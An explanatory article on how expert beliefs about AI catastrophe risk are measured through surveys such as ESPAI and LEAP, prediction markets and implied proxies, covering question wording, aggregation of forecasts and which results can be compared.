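# Using market prices and surveys as proxies for expert beliefs about AI risk

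## What does it mean to measure an expert's belief about AI risk by proxy?

AI researchers, the companies that employ them and the investors who fund the work all hold views on how likely advanced AI is to end in catastrophe. Governments, journalists and other researchers want to know those views but cannot observe them directly. The beliefs are often vague even to the people who hold them, and they mostly concern events that have not happened. It may never be possible to check who was right, since no one would be left to do so if humanity died out. People therefore rely on proxies, which are observable numbers that stand in for beliefs, such as a survey answer, the price of a bet, an interest rate or the size of an investment budget.

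Experts disagree enough about AI risk that the choice of proxy matters a lot. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, opens with estimates from two well-known computer scientists. Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 99%, and Yann LeCun puts it at effectively zero. Averaging their estimates gives about 50%, which is far from what either of them believes.

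### Belief as a number

On the subjective view, a probability is a degree of belief, meaning how confident a person is on a scale from 0 to 1. Philosophers have long used betting to define this number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* describes a version in which a person believes in an event to degree p when p is the price at which they would as readily buy as sell a bet that pays 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. For example, someone who thinks 20 cents is a fair price for a bet that pays 1 dollar if it rains believes in rain to degree 0.2.

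This assumes that each person has exactly one such price, and the encyclopedia lists ways the assumption can fail. A person may refuse to bet at all. Or she may buy only below 2 cents and sell only above 15, in which case her belief is a range, and any single figure she gives on a form depends partly on the form. She may also have reasons to bet against her real opinion. Some events would also make the prize worthless. For example, during the solar eclipse of August 1999, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* add the related objection that the fair price of a bet measures the chance that the event happens *and* that somebody pays out, which can be much lower than the chance of the event alone.

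One repair is to define the belief by the odds a person regards as fair, whether or not she ever bets. But betting was attractive as a measure because outsiders could observe it, and under this definition they again have to ask her what she believes.

A group's summary figure is a further step away from anyone's belief. If nine researchers say 1% and a tenth says 91%, the median is 1% and the mean is 10%, which none of them believes. In January 2025, the answers of 135 forecasters to the question *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* on the forecasting platform Metaculus had a median of 75% and a mean of 64.1%.

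Readers can also easily mistake a precise estimate of a group's average belief for agreement within the group. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report the 2023 round of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts runs among authors at leading AI venues. The error band around the average forecast was narrower than in 2022, but Grace and colleagues point out that this was because more people answered, not because their forecasts had converged.

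### Three families of proxy

The simplest kind of proxy is a stated belief, which an expert gives in answer to a question in a one-off survey, on a standing panel or on a forecasting platform. Risk analysts call the formal version expert elicitation, which *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) defines as formalized methods for drawing out expert judgments and combining them into probabilities. The questioner can ask about any event, including human extinction. The weakness is that respondents usually face no penalty for a wrong answer.

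Prediction markets let people trade on their beliefs. The basic instrument is a binary contract with two sides, YES and NO. YES pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. People commonly read a YES price of 30 cents as a 30% chance of the event, though traders' budgets and appetite for risk can pull the price away from what they believe. Kalshi and Polymarket use real money, while Manifold uses play money.

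The remaining proxies are implied beliefs, which analysts infer from prices or conduct that serve some other purpose. One possible source is the real interest rate, which is the interest rate minus expected inflation. A loan at 5% when people expect 3% inflation has a real rate of about 2%. People who expect to be far richer in twenty years, or dead, have less reason to save today, so borrowers would have to offer them higher real rates. An economist can try to infer those expectations from the rate. Similarly, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND, treat large technology firms' investment as an implicit forecast of transformative AI. They caution that a firm may spend because it fears a rival developing it first, however likely the firm thinks that is. The firms that spend most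 are also often the ones making the boldest public claims, so their spending does not independently confirm those claims.

A survey respondent answers the exact question the surveyor is interested in, but has nothing at stake in the answer. A bond investor has a lot of money at stake but isn't answering a question about AI, so an analyst has to infer beliefs about AI from the bond price using a model, which can be wrong.

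### From a mind to a published figure

Ines, a hypothetical machine-learning researcher, thinks it unlikely but far from absurd that AI will end badly for humanity. Several things have to happen before her belief contributes to a number in a newspaper.

A survey can measure Ines's belief only if it reaches her and she replies. In 2023, ESPAI's organizers contacted people who had published in six major AI venues the previous year, and 15% took the survey. Grace and colleagues consider that rate normal for a large expert survey, but the results could still be skewed if worried researchers were more or less likely to respond than bored ones. A market reflects Ines's belief only if she trades, and her influence grows with the money she brings. Most trading on these sites is on other subjects. According to Asterisk (2026), sports betting makes up roughly 90% of Kalshi's trading volume, while sports,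 cryptocurrency prices and elections make up over 80% of Polymarket's. The magazine found only some dozens of markets that track AI. Those on which laboratory will have the top model on a given date had about $25 million in volume, but they measure expectations about rankings, not danger. The magazine also suggests that a few people staking thousands of dollars each may account for the volume in some busy markets.

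The question also has to name a specific event, and "ends badly" is too vague. A forecasting question or contract needs resolution criteria, the written rules that decide which side was right. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* quotes a Manifold market that sets a threshold of $1 billion of damage, counts each death as $10 million, and excludes losses from a falling share price. If Ines skims the rules or has something broader in mind, her number will be for a different event from the one the rules define. Narrow criteria can also bias estimates in a consistent direction. Sarma and colleagues argue that market dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work) are probably earlier than survey dates, because platforms must pick concrete, checkable criteria and narrower targets are easier to hit.

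An expert answering an ordinary survey has only her conscience and her interest in the subject to make her answer honestly and carefully. Forecasting platforms score people once the outcome is known, which works for next year's events but not for the year 2100. As a substitute, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a contest between subject experts and superforecasters (people selected for a record of accurate forecasts on questions that have since been settled), had participants also predict one another's forecasts. Those predictions can be scored immediately, but the scores reward knowing other people's opinions. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) notes that the fifth of superforecasters who best predicted others' forecasts put the risk of human extinction from all causes by 2100 at 0.4%, while the worst fifth put it at 7%. The report suggests that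 the better predictors understood their opponents' arguments better. That is possible, but people with unusual views may assume that others share them, and so predict others badly for reasons that have no bearing on extinction.

Money is a stronger incentive, though not always an incentive to be accurate. Traders who bet on a distant question must lock up their capital until it settles. Sarma and colleagues add that people with stakes in AI companies may want to move a price to influence the story around AI. This is easiest when liquidity is low, meaning that even a small trade shifts the price.

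The next step is to pool the answers. To pool date forecasts, Grace and colleagues took three pairs of year and probability from each respondent, fitted a smooth curve through them, and averaged the curves. The average curve reaches 50% in 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That year is not the median of the dates individual researchers gave. A market instead pools beliefs through the money people trade, settling at a price where no one wants to trade further.

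Errors can still enter when the number goes into print. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which questions experts, superforecasters and the public in repeated waves, and it had to revise Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* for this reason. A critic writing as titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, set out the problem: one question had asked panellists to predict other panellists' answers, and the report had not treated the results accordingly. The difference is real. A panellist who expects 30% of her colleagues to pick some scenario has not given that scenario a 30% chance. The RAND review contains a slip of its own. In a passage on framing effects it attaches to ESPAI's HLMI date the words "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", which come from an older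 survey and set a much lower bar than "every task". (Language models drafted most of the review's prose, as it discloses, and its researchers checked the result.)

### Whose belief it is

"Experts" covers several populations that have little in common apart from turning up in the same headlines.

- AI researchers at large are the people who publish at the main conferences, and ESPAI samples them. They know the technology. Grace and colleagues say plainly that they know of no unusual forecasting skill among them.
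- Safety specialists work on keeping AI systems from doing harm. They have usually thought longest about the question, but many of them chose the field because they were already worried. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that the respondents least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned. Learning about the arguments might raise concern, or concern might lead people to learn the arguments, and a single survey cannot separate the two.
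- Staff of AI companies may see systems before the public does. They also have salaries, shares and an employer's reputation to think about when they speak.
- Superforecasters have a track record, mostly on other subjects. The 60 on the LEAP panel earned theirs in geopolitical tournaments, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Nobody knows how far that skill carries over to unprecedented events decades away.
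- Traders on prediction markets are whoever opens an account and puts money in.
- Bond investors include pension funds, insurers, banks and governments. Their trades set interest rates, and few of them study AI for a living.

Sources differ in whom they count as an expert. ESPAI's experts are all published AI researchers, while LEAP's include computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people from industry. It is not obvious who would be the right people to ask. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* reports workshop participants' complaints that experts are scarce and that few know both AI development and the fields where the harm would occur, such as cyber attacks.

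A market price reflects the views of the people who trade, who need not be experts. It may still contain expert knowledge, because traders can read what experts write. But if traders base their price on the surveys, it should not count as a second piece of evidence.

### Which event it is about

People often reduce an expert's beliefs about AI risk to one number, "P(doom)", but they use that term for the probabilities of at least four different kinds of event.

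ESPAI describes an extinction-level outcome as "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a global catastrophe as an event that kills more than a tenth of the world's population (about 800 million people today) within five years, counting only people alive at the start of that period. The same survey, LEAP, has a question on a smaller harm event, with a threshold of 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* sets the threshold for a catastrophe at more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage, so a purely financial disaster could be a catastrophe there but a smaller harm event in LEAP. The remaining event is the arrival of very capable AI, which is not itself a harm. ESPAI's version is high-level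 machine intelligence (HLMI), while Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI).

Ines can hold a different number for each without contradicting herself. Her figures below are invented and all refer to the period up to 2100.

| Event | What has to happen | Ines's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller harm event | AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 95% |
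| Arrival of very capable AI | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 80% |
| Global catastrophe | AI leads to the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years | 6% |
| Extinction-level outcome | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |

Ines's two lowest figures are for global catastrophe and an extinction-level outcome, which overlap, but neither contains the other. She gives 4% to a disaster that kills more than a tenth of humanity and from which the survivors recover, 2% to mass death that ends in extinction or permanent loss of control, and 3% to people permanently losing control without many of them dying. Her probability of global catastrophe is therefore 4 + 2 = 6%, and her probability of an extinction-level outcome is 2 + 3 = 5%. Someone who found loss of control without mass death more plausible could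 coherently think an extinction-level outcome more likely than global catastrophe.

She has a fifth number if the questioner adds a condition. Suppose she thinks an extinction-level outcome could happen only after HLMI arrives. If asked to assume that HLMI arrives by 2100, she should answer 0.05 / 0.80, or 6.25%. Surveyors often add such conditions. One ESPAI question is conditional on HLMI existing at some point, and the FRI asks about catastrophe separately for slow and rapid AI progress.

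Real panels show the same spread. In mid-2026, the median LEAP expert gave the smaller harm event a 62% chance of happening by 2050. For an AI-related global catastrophe by the same year, the median was 1% if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. On Metaculus, the question with the 75% median required 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage by 2032. A version that required 1,000 deaths or $200 billion had a median of 25%. Only 36 people had answered that version, so part of the drop may be due to differences in who answered.

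## How are surveys of AI experts built, and what do they report?

### Whom ESPAI's organizers ask

The organizers of ESPAI choose a list of publication venues and email every recent author there whose address they can find, rather than picking experts by reputation. In 2022 the list covered two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. For 2023, Grace and colleagues added three more conferences and a journal, and the number of respondents rose from 738 to 2,778. Outsiders can check a rule like this, but not an organizer's case-by-case judgments of expertise. However, the rule counts a doctoral student with one accepted paper as an expert and excludes an engineer who has trained large models for years without publishing.

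AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes how the team recruited respondents for its 2023 survey. The roughly 20,000 invitations described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, to make it harder for people to decide whether to take part based on their views about risk. The team also announced the survey in advance, sent many reminders and offered respondents $50. Of those who took part, 95% finished the survey.

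The survey takes about 15 minutes, which is far too short for all the questions the organizers want to ask, so they put most questions to a random subset of between 5% and 50% of respondents. In 2023, for example, each person got four of 39 questions about when AI would be able to do a particular task, so each task drew about 250 estimates. Because the subsets are random, each is a fair sample of everyone who took the survey. When an extinction question has 655 answers in a survey of 2,778 people, this is mainly because most of them were never shown it. At least 90% of the people who saw any given standard question answered it.

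Random assignment also lets the organizers test their wording. They give two or three versions of a question to different groups, and if the answers differ by more than chance would explain, the wording caused the difference.

### From three answers to a curve

Each respondent supplies three pairs of year and probability in one of two ways. Half the respondents say how many years it will take until the chance of the event reaches 10%, 50% and 90%, which AI Impacts calls the fixed-probabilities framing. The other half get the fixed-years framing and give the chance that the event happens within a set number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50.

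Three points on a graph do not show what the respondent believes about the years in between, so Grace and colleagues fill the gaps by fitting a gamma distribution, a family of curves for waiting times. The probability density at t years from now is proportional to t^(k−1) · e^(−t/θ), where k sets the shape of the curve and θ stretches it over a longer or shorter period. The cumulative version, F(t), is the chance that the event has happened within t years, which starts at zero today and rises towards 100%.

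Suppose a respondent gives 10 years for a 10% chance of an event, 20 years for 50% and 40 years for 90%. A gamma curve with k = 4 and θ = 5.45 years puts the chances at those dates at 11%, 50% and 93%. The match is close but not exact, because a curve with two adjustable numbers usually cannot pass through three points. The curve must also approach 100% over time, so it cannot represent someone who sees a 20% chance that the event never happens.

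The pooled forecast is the average of everybody's curves, year by year:

F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

A second respondent might expect everything to take four times as long, with an even chance after 80 years. After 37 years, the first respondent's curve is at 91% and the second's is at 9%, which average to 50%. The pooled forecast is therefore 37 years, although the midpoint between their own 50% dates is 50 years. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement calls, so ESPAI's published dates depend on those choices as well as on the respondents' answers.

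### What researchers answered in 2023

Respondents estimated when HLMI would be feasible, not when people would adopt it, assuming that science continued without major disruption. The pooled curve, based on 1,714 respondents, reaches a 10% probability in 2027 and 50% in 2047. The 50% date was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey, so it moved one year earlier over the first six years and thirteen years earlier over the next fourteen months, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT.

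A separate group of 774 respondents answered questions about the "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their pooled curve reached 50% only in 2116. The two events sound nearly the same, so the 69-year gap shows how much a question's wording can affect the answers.

Extinction came up in two places in the survey. In one question, all respondents were told to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median probability for the worst outcome was 5% and the mean was 9%. Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of that group gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

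Each respondent also got one of three more direct questions:

- The general version asked for the probability that future AI advances cause an extinction-level outcome, with no time limit. The median of 1,321 answers was 5%, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the mean as 16.2%. Some 47% of respondents said 10% or more.
- A second version asked about the same outcome as a result of humans being unable to control advanced AI. The median of 661 answers was 10%, and 51% said 10% or more.
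- A third version repeated the general question with a limit of 100 years. The median of 655 answers was 5%, and 41% said 10% or more.

Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so no consistent person could give the second version a higher probability than the first. But different people answered the two versions, so the group's answers can conflict even if each person is consistent. AI Impacts concludes more cautiously that if the median researcher sees a 5% risk within a century, the median risk over all time should be at least 5%.

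Respondents' estimates of risk have not moved in step with their forecasts of when HLMI will arrive. Between 2022 and 2023, the share who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%, even though the pooled forecast for HLMI moved thirteen years closer. The median probability of extremely bad outcomes was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Grace and colleagues also cite a separate 2019 survey, which offered the same five outcomes to researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML. Its 524 participants gave the worst outcome a median probability of 2%. It seems unlikely that researchers became less worried in 2019 and then more worried again by 2022, so a difference of a few percentage points between surveys may not mean much.

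### The 2024 round

The organizers ran ESPAI again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. They sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio. After they removed people invited by mistake, 1,580 respondents remained. The 50% date for HLMI moved earlier again, to 2042, and the date for full automation of labor moved to 2098.

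On the general extinction question, the median was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Across all three versions, 51% of the 1,489 respondents put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania reports a median of 10% from a December 2024 survey that is evidently this one, with a quarter of researchers putting the risk at 1% or less and another quarter at 25% or more.

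The median on the general question rose from 5% to 10% between the two rounds, which makes the change look larger than it was. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a median can stay at 5% for years and then jump to 10% when a few more respondents answer 10% or more. Across the three versions from 2023 combined, about 46.5% of respondents answered 10% or more, compared with 51% a year later. The mean on the general question rose by only two percentage points. Part of that rise could come from differences in who replied, since the response rate fell by a third.

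Portfolio adds that the organizers think researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues on the list. This is a problem for anyone using ESPAI to learn what the people building the most advanced systems believe. The answers were also 21 months old when published, so they are evidence of what researchers thought at the end of 2024.

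Respondents disagreed about what to do, despite their high estimates of the risk. Asked which pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose faster than at present, 34% slower and 29% the current speed. False information was a more common worry than extinction. When respondents rated scenarios for the next thirty years, 83% said that the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern, while fewer than half said so about scenarios in which a powerful AI has badly set goals.

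### How LEAP differs

ESPAI's organizers approach a new list of authors in each round. The FRI instead sends monthly surveys to a standing panel, as *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) explains. Because analysts can follow the same people over time, a change in the results is more likely to reflect people changing their minds. The panel's earlier surveys in 2026 covered subjects such as robotics, the economy, geopolitics and the automation of AI research.

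Panellists can also write down their reasons, which helps to show why they disagree. Their disagreements are wide. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 question on whether AI would by 2040 solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a handful of famous mathematical problems that carry a million-dollar reward. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81%, while another quarter put it at 30%. The median of such a panel falls between the camps and doesn't explain why they differ.

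LEAP's other distinctive feature is the scenario question, in which the FRI asks every panellist to assume a particular rate of AI progress up to 2030. This separates disagreement about how dangerous powerful AI would be from disagreement about how soon anyone will build it, either of which can lead panellists to give different risk estimates. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid scenario it can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks.

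### LEAP's Wave 9

Wave 9, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, dealt with major risks. The median expert gave these probabilities of an AI-related global catastrophe:

| By the end of | If progress to 2030 is slow | If progress to 2030 is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The Forecasting Research Institute summarizes this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold.

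Each column gives the experts' estimate of the risk under one scenario, so an overall estimate would also depend on how likely they think each scenario is. For example, Ines, the hypothetical researcher whose overall figure for global catastrophe was 6%, could accept both medians for 2100 and think the scenarios equally likely: 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 10% = 6%. Someone who gave rapid progress a one in eight chance would arrive at 3%. Both calculations leave out the possibility of progress at some speed in between. A newspaper that reported "experts see a 10% risk of catastrophe" would be omitting that the figure assumes rapid progress.

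The gap between the columns may reflect more than speed, so slowing AI down would not necessarily remove four-fifths of the risk. Experts may have imagined that a world with rapid progress would differ in other ways too, for example by having weaker regulation or fiercer competition between countries. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves governments and societies less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster could ever reach the threshold of a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to come first and frighten governments into acting.

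The FRI also asked about global catastrophes from any cause. In the scenario where AI progresses rapidly, the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 15%, and the chance of an AI-related one at 10%. The institute then divided each expert's AI figure by their total. The median share was 67% in the rapid scenario and about 30% in the slow one. Experts disagreed partly about which catastrophes to count as AI-related. Those who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so entangled with other dangers that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine, while others treated the main non-AI dangers as separate.

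Experts gave the smaller harm event a median 62% chance of happening by the end of 2050, compared with 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Experts and superforecasters gave even odds that such an event, if it happens at all, will happen by 2035. They most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. The gap between the experts and the public fits a wider pattern. Portfolio reports that the public expected less AI progress than the experts did on 71% of LEAP's forecasts, which gives the public less reason to expect a disaster from AI.

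The median expert in the wave gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two models from the AI company Anthropic. The suspension did not count because the question required a restriction on a model's initial release, and Anthropic had already released both. The FRI announced that its next wave would cover the benefits of AI.

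### A survey of people who work on existential risk

In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small invitation-only meeting, asked attendees for "the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The attendees were leading figures in AI safety and in the wider effort to prevent human extinction. Among the 59 who let the organizers publish their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and nine people said 70% or more.

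These numbers are much higher than ESPAI's, as one would expect from a field that many people enter because they are already worried. The results also reflect selection, since the organizers chose whom to invite and the people invited chose whether to respond. The survey is useful for learning what this community believes, but it provides little evidence about the views of AI researchers in general.

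Even within this like-minded group, people read the question differently. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they did not think would necessarily make the future bad. Another would not call it disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on the future, whether or not humans as they are today still existed. Two people with the same expectations could therefore have given quite different numbers. ESPAI's phrase "similarly permanent and severe" reduces this ambiguity somewhat by limiting disempowerment to cases on the scale of extinction.

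The organizers also asked when there would be a 50% chance of AGI, which they defined as AI able to fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. The median answer was 2033. Respondents who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was weak (r = −0.25, where −1 is a perfect negative correlation and 0 is no correlation).

### Which results can be compared

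The table below adds two surveys for contrast. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, not counting disempowerment. Grace and colleagues report that the median estimate was 0.38% among the 88 superforecasters and 3% among the AI experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds that lets participants revise their answers after seeing how the group responded. The 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk separately, assuming business as usual.

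| Who answered | When | Event | Horizon | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, general question (1,321 AI authors) | October 2023 | AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| ESPAI, loss-of-control question (661) | October 2023 | Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | None | Median 10% |
| ESPAI, 100-year question (655) | October 2023 | Same as the general question | 100 years | Median 5% |
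| ESPAI, long-run question (2,704) | October 2023 | HLMI's impact is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", assuming HLMI exists | Long run | Median 5%, mean 9% |
| ESPAI, general question (some of the 1,489 who answered any version) | December 2024 | Same as in 2023 | None | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Persuasion Tournament superforecasters (88) | 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | Median 0.38% |
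| Persuasion Tournament AI experts | 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | Median 3% |
| LEAP experts | May–June 2026 | AI-related catastrophe kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | Median 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| LEAP experts, superforecasters and public | May–June 2026 | AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage | 2050 | Medians 62%, 70% and 35% |
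| Summit attendees (59) | February 2026 | Human extinction or permanent human disempowerment, from any cause | 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| Delphi experts (272) | Late 2025 | A given AI risk leads to, for example, over 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses | 2025–2030 | Above 10% for 18 of 24 risks |

The two rounds of ESPAI's general question give the safest comparison over time, since the wording and recruitment method stayed the same. The three groups in LEAP's harm-event row answered the same question at the same time, so the differences between their answers reflect differences between the groups. The same holds for the tournament's superforecasters and AI experts. LEAP's slow and rapid figures come from the same panel and differ only in the scenario.

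The Summit result is not directly comparable to the answers to ESPAI's 100-year question, although the outcomes are similar and the periods overlap. The Summit question covered every cause of extinction, including nuclear war and engineered diseases, so it is impossible to tell how much of the 25% is about AI. The two surveys also used different wording and sampled different populations.

The Delphi result is more like LEAP's harm event, which a purely financial loss can also satisfy, than like a forecast of extinction. But Delphi's horizon ends twenty years earlier, and it covers 24 separate risks. Their probabilities cannot simply be added together, because one disaster could count under several of them.

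The 10% figures in ESPAI's 2024 round and LEAP's rapid scenario are answers to different questions, so they don't show that the two groups of experts agree. ESPAI's respondents estimated the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, at any time and at whatever speed AI develops. LEAP's experts estimated the chance of mass death before the end of 2100, assuming that AI matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030. A person could consistently answer 10% to one question and 1% to the other.

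## How far do wording and the choice of respondents change a survey's answer?

### Every task or every occupation

ESPAI's clearest test of wording is a pair of questions from 2023, for which Grace and colleagues got 50% dates of 2047 for every task (HLMI) and 2116 for every occupation (full automation of labor). These dates should be close together, because an occupation consists of tasks, or can be seen as one large, complicated task. Once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation, so full automation of labor should come no later than HLMI.

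The gap was even wider in the earlier rounds, at more than 70 years in 2016 and more than 100 in 2022. It also appears for single jobs in the 2023 chart of pooled dates, where "surgeon" and "AI researcher" both come after HLMI. As a group, respondents expected machines to do every task, including surgery, before machines could do the job of a surgeon.

Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but they point to two differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, so anyone who thinks a war or a ban is likely had a reason to give a later date for occupations. The question about all occupations also came after respondents had made forecasts for four specific jobs and named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a hard case may have made them more doubtful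 about the automation of all occupations. Another possible explanation is that people don't think of a job as a bundle of tasks.

Sarma and colleagues suggest another explanation, that full automation of labor requires economic deployment as well as capability. But both definitions include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", so the question doesn't require deployment. Some respondents may have ignored the instruction, since it is hard to imagine an economy that could be fully automated without imagining that it has been.

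The gap looks larger in years than in probabilities. The HLMI curve rises from 10% in 2027 to 50% in 2047, or two percentage points a year. The curve for occupations rises from 10% in 2037 to 50% in 2116, or about half a point a year. Wording that lowers everyone's estimates by five points would therefore delay the 50% date by about ten years for occupations, but by only two and a half years for HLMI. The two forecasts are only ten years apart at the 10% mark, compared with 69 years at the 50% mark.

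The format of a question can also change the forecast date, even when the event is the same. Respondents who named the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance put it 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. That 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The 2047 forecast is therefore partly a product of averaging two formats that produce different dates. The format doesn't explain the shift between surveys, though, because the organizers split respondents between the two formats in both rounds.

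### Four ways to ask about extinction

Depending on the version of the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents in 2023 gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

| Version | Assumes HLMI will exist? | Cause | Time limit | Form of the answer | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run | Yes | HLMI | None | Divide 100% among five outcomes | 38% |
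| 100-year | No | Future AI advances | 100 years | One probability | 41% |
| General | No | Future AI advances | None | One probability | 47% |
| Loss-of-control | No | Humans' inability to control advanced AI | None | One probability | 51% |

The long-run version also asks about a vaguer outcome, "extremely bad", where the other three specify extinction or similarly severe disempowerment.

The share fell from 47% to 41% when the question added a time limit, as it should, and the drop is larger than chance would usually produce in samples of this size. The share was four points higher when the question narrowed the cause to loss of control, although a narrower question should not get a higher answer. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. But the loss-of-control version also had a higher median than the general one in 2022, so chance is probably not the whole explanation.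 Naming a cause may make the outcome easier to imagine. Few people choose a number between 5% and 10%, so the medians of 5% and 10% make the inconsistency look larger than it is, as they did with the change between the 2023 and 2024 rounds.

The long-run version has the lowest share in the table, and its mean was 9%, compared with 16.2% for the general version. Its wording should have produced higher estimates, because it tells respondents to assume that HLMI will arrive, and "extremely bad" arguably covers more than extinction and permanent disempowerment. Different respondents can't explain the gap, because nearly everyone answered the long-run version along with one of the other three. The most likely explanation is that dividing 100% among five outcomes makes respondents consider the good ones, which they can forget when filling in a single box.

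A spread of 13 percentage points is small compared with a 69-year gap in dates. It supports the claim that a large minority of respondents will give extinction-level outcomes at least a 10% chance when asked for a percentage. But all four versions mention extinction and use percentages, so comparing them can't show how either choice affects the answers.

### Percentages, odds and round numbers

Alongside its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the FRI tested how the way a question is asked affects the answer. When it first asked 912 college graduates for percentages, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 2%, close to the AI experts' 3%. In a follow-up survey of the same sample, it gave them examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1-in-X". According to Grace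 and colleagues, the answers differed by nearly six orders of magnitude (a full six below 2% would be 1 in 50 million).

The follow-up changed two things at once, so we can't tell from it whether the examples or the answer format lowered the estimates. Either could plausibly have done so. A person who thinks extinction is "very unlikely" and sees a percentage box will enter a small percentage, and the small percentages people meet in daily life are numbers like 1, 2 and 5. If the same person has just read about lightning, they will look for a number that makes extinction seem rarer than lightning.

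The lower numbers are not necessarily the true ones. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns against asking readers to compare risks in the "1 in X" form, because a larger X means a smaller risk and some people get this backwards. It also notes that percentages are awkward below 1%, where they need decimals. It favours frequencies with a fixed denominator, such as 3 in every 100,000, which neither of the FRI's formats used.

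AI Impacts doubts that ESPAI's respondents say 5% when they mean something tiny. A researcher whose real guess is 0.0001% but who feels obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1. Some of the zeros and ones may well stand for small fractions of a percent, but correcting them would not change the median. Many respondents also gave 10%, 20% or 50%, and it would be strange if all of them were trying to write a minuscule number. AI Impacts adds that it knows of only one observation of the FRI's effect.

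This is a good answer to the idea that people round their beliefs up, but a weaker one to the idea that many respondents have no number in mind until they see the answer box. Someone who thinks only "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out" has no precise figure, such as 0.0001%, to round up. The answer format may then largely determine the number they give, and 5% is a natural way to express that attitude as a percentage.

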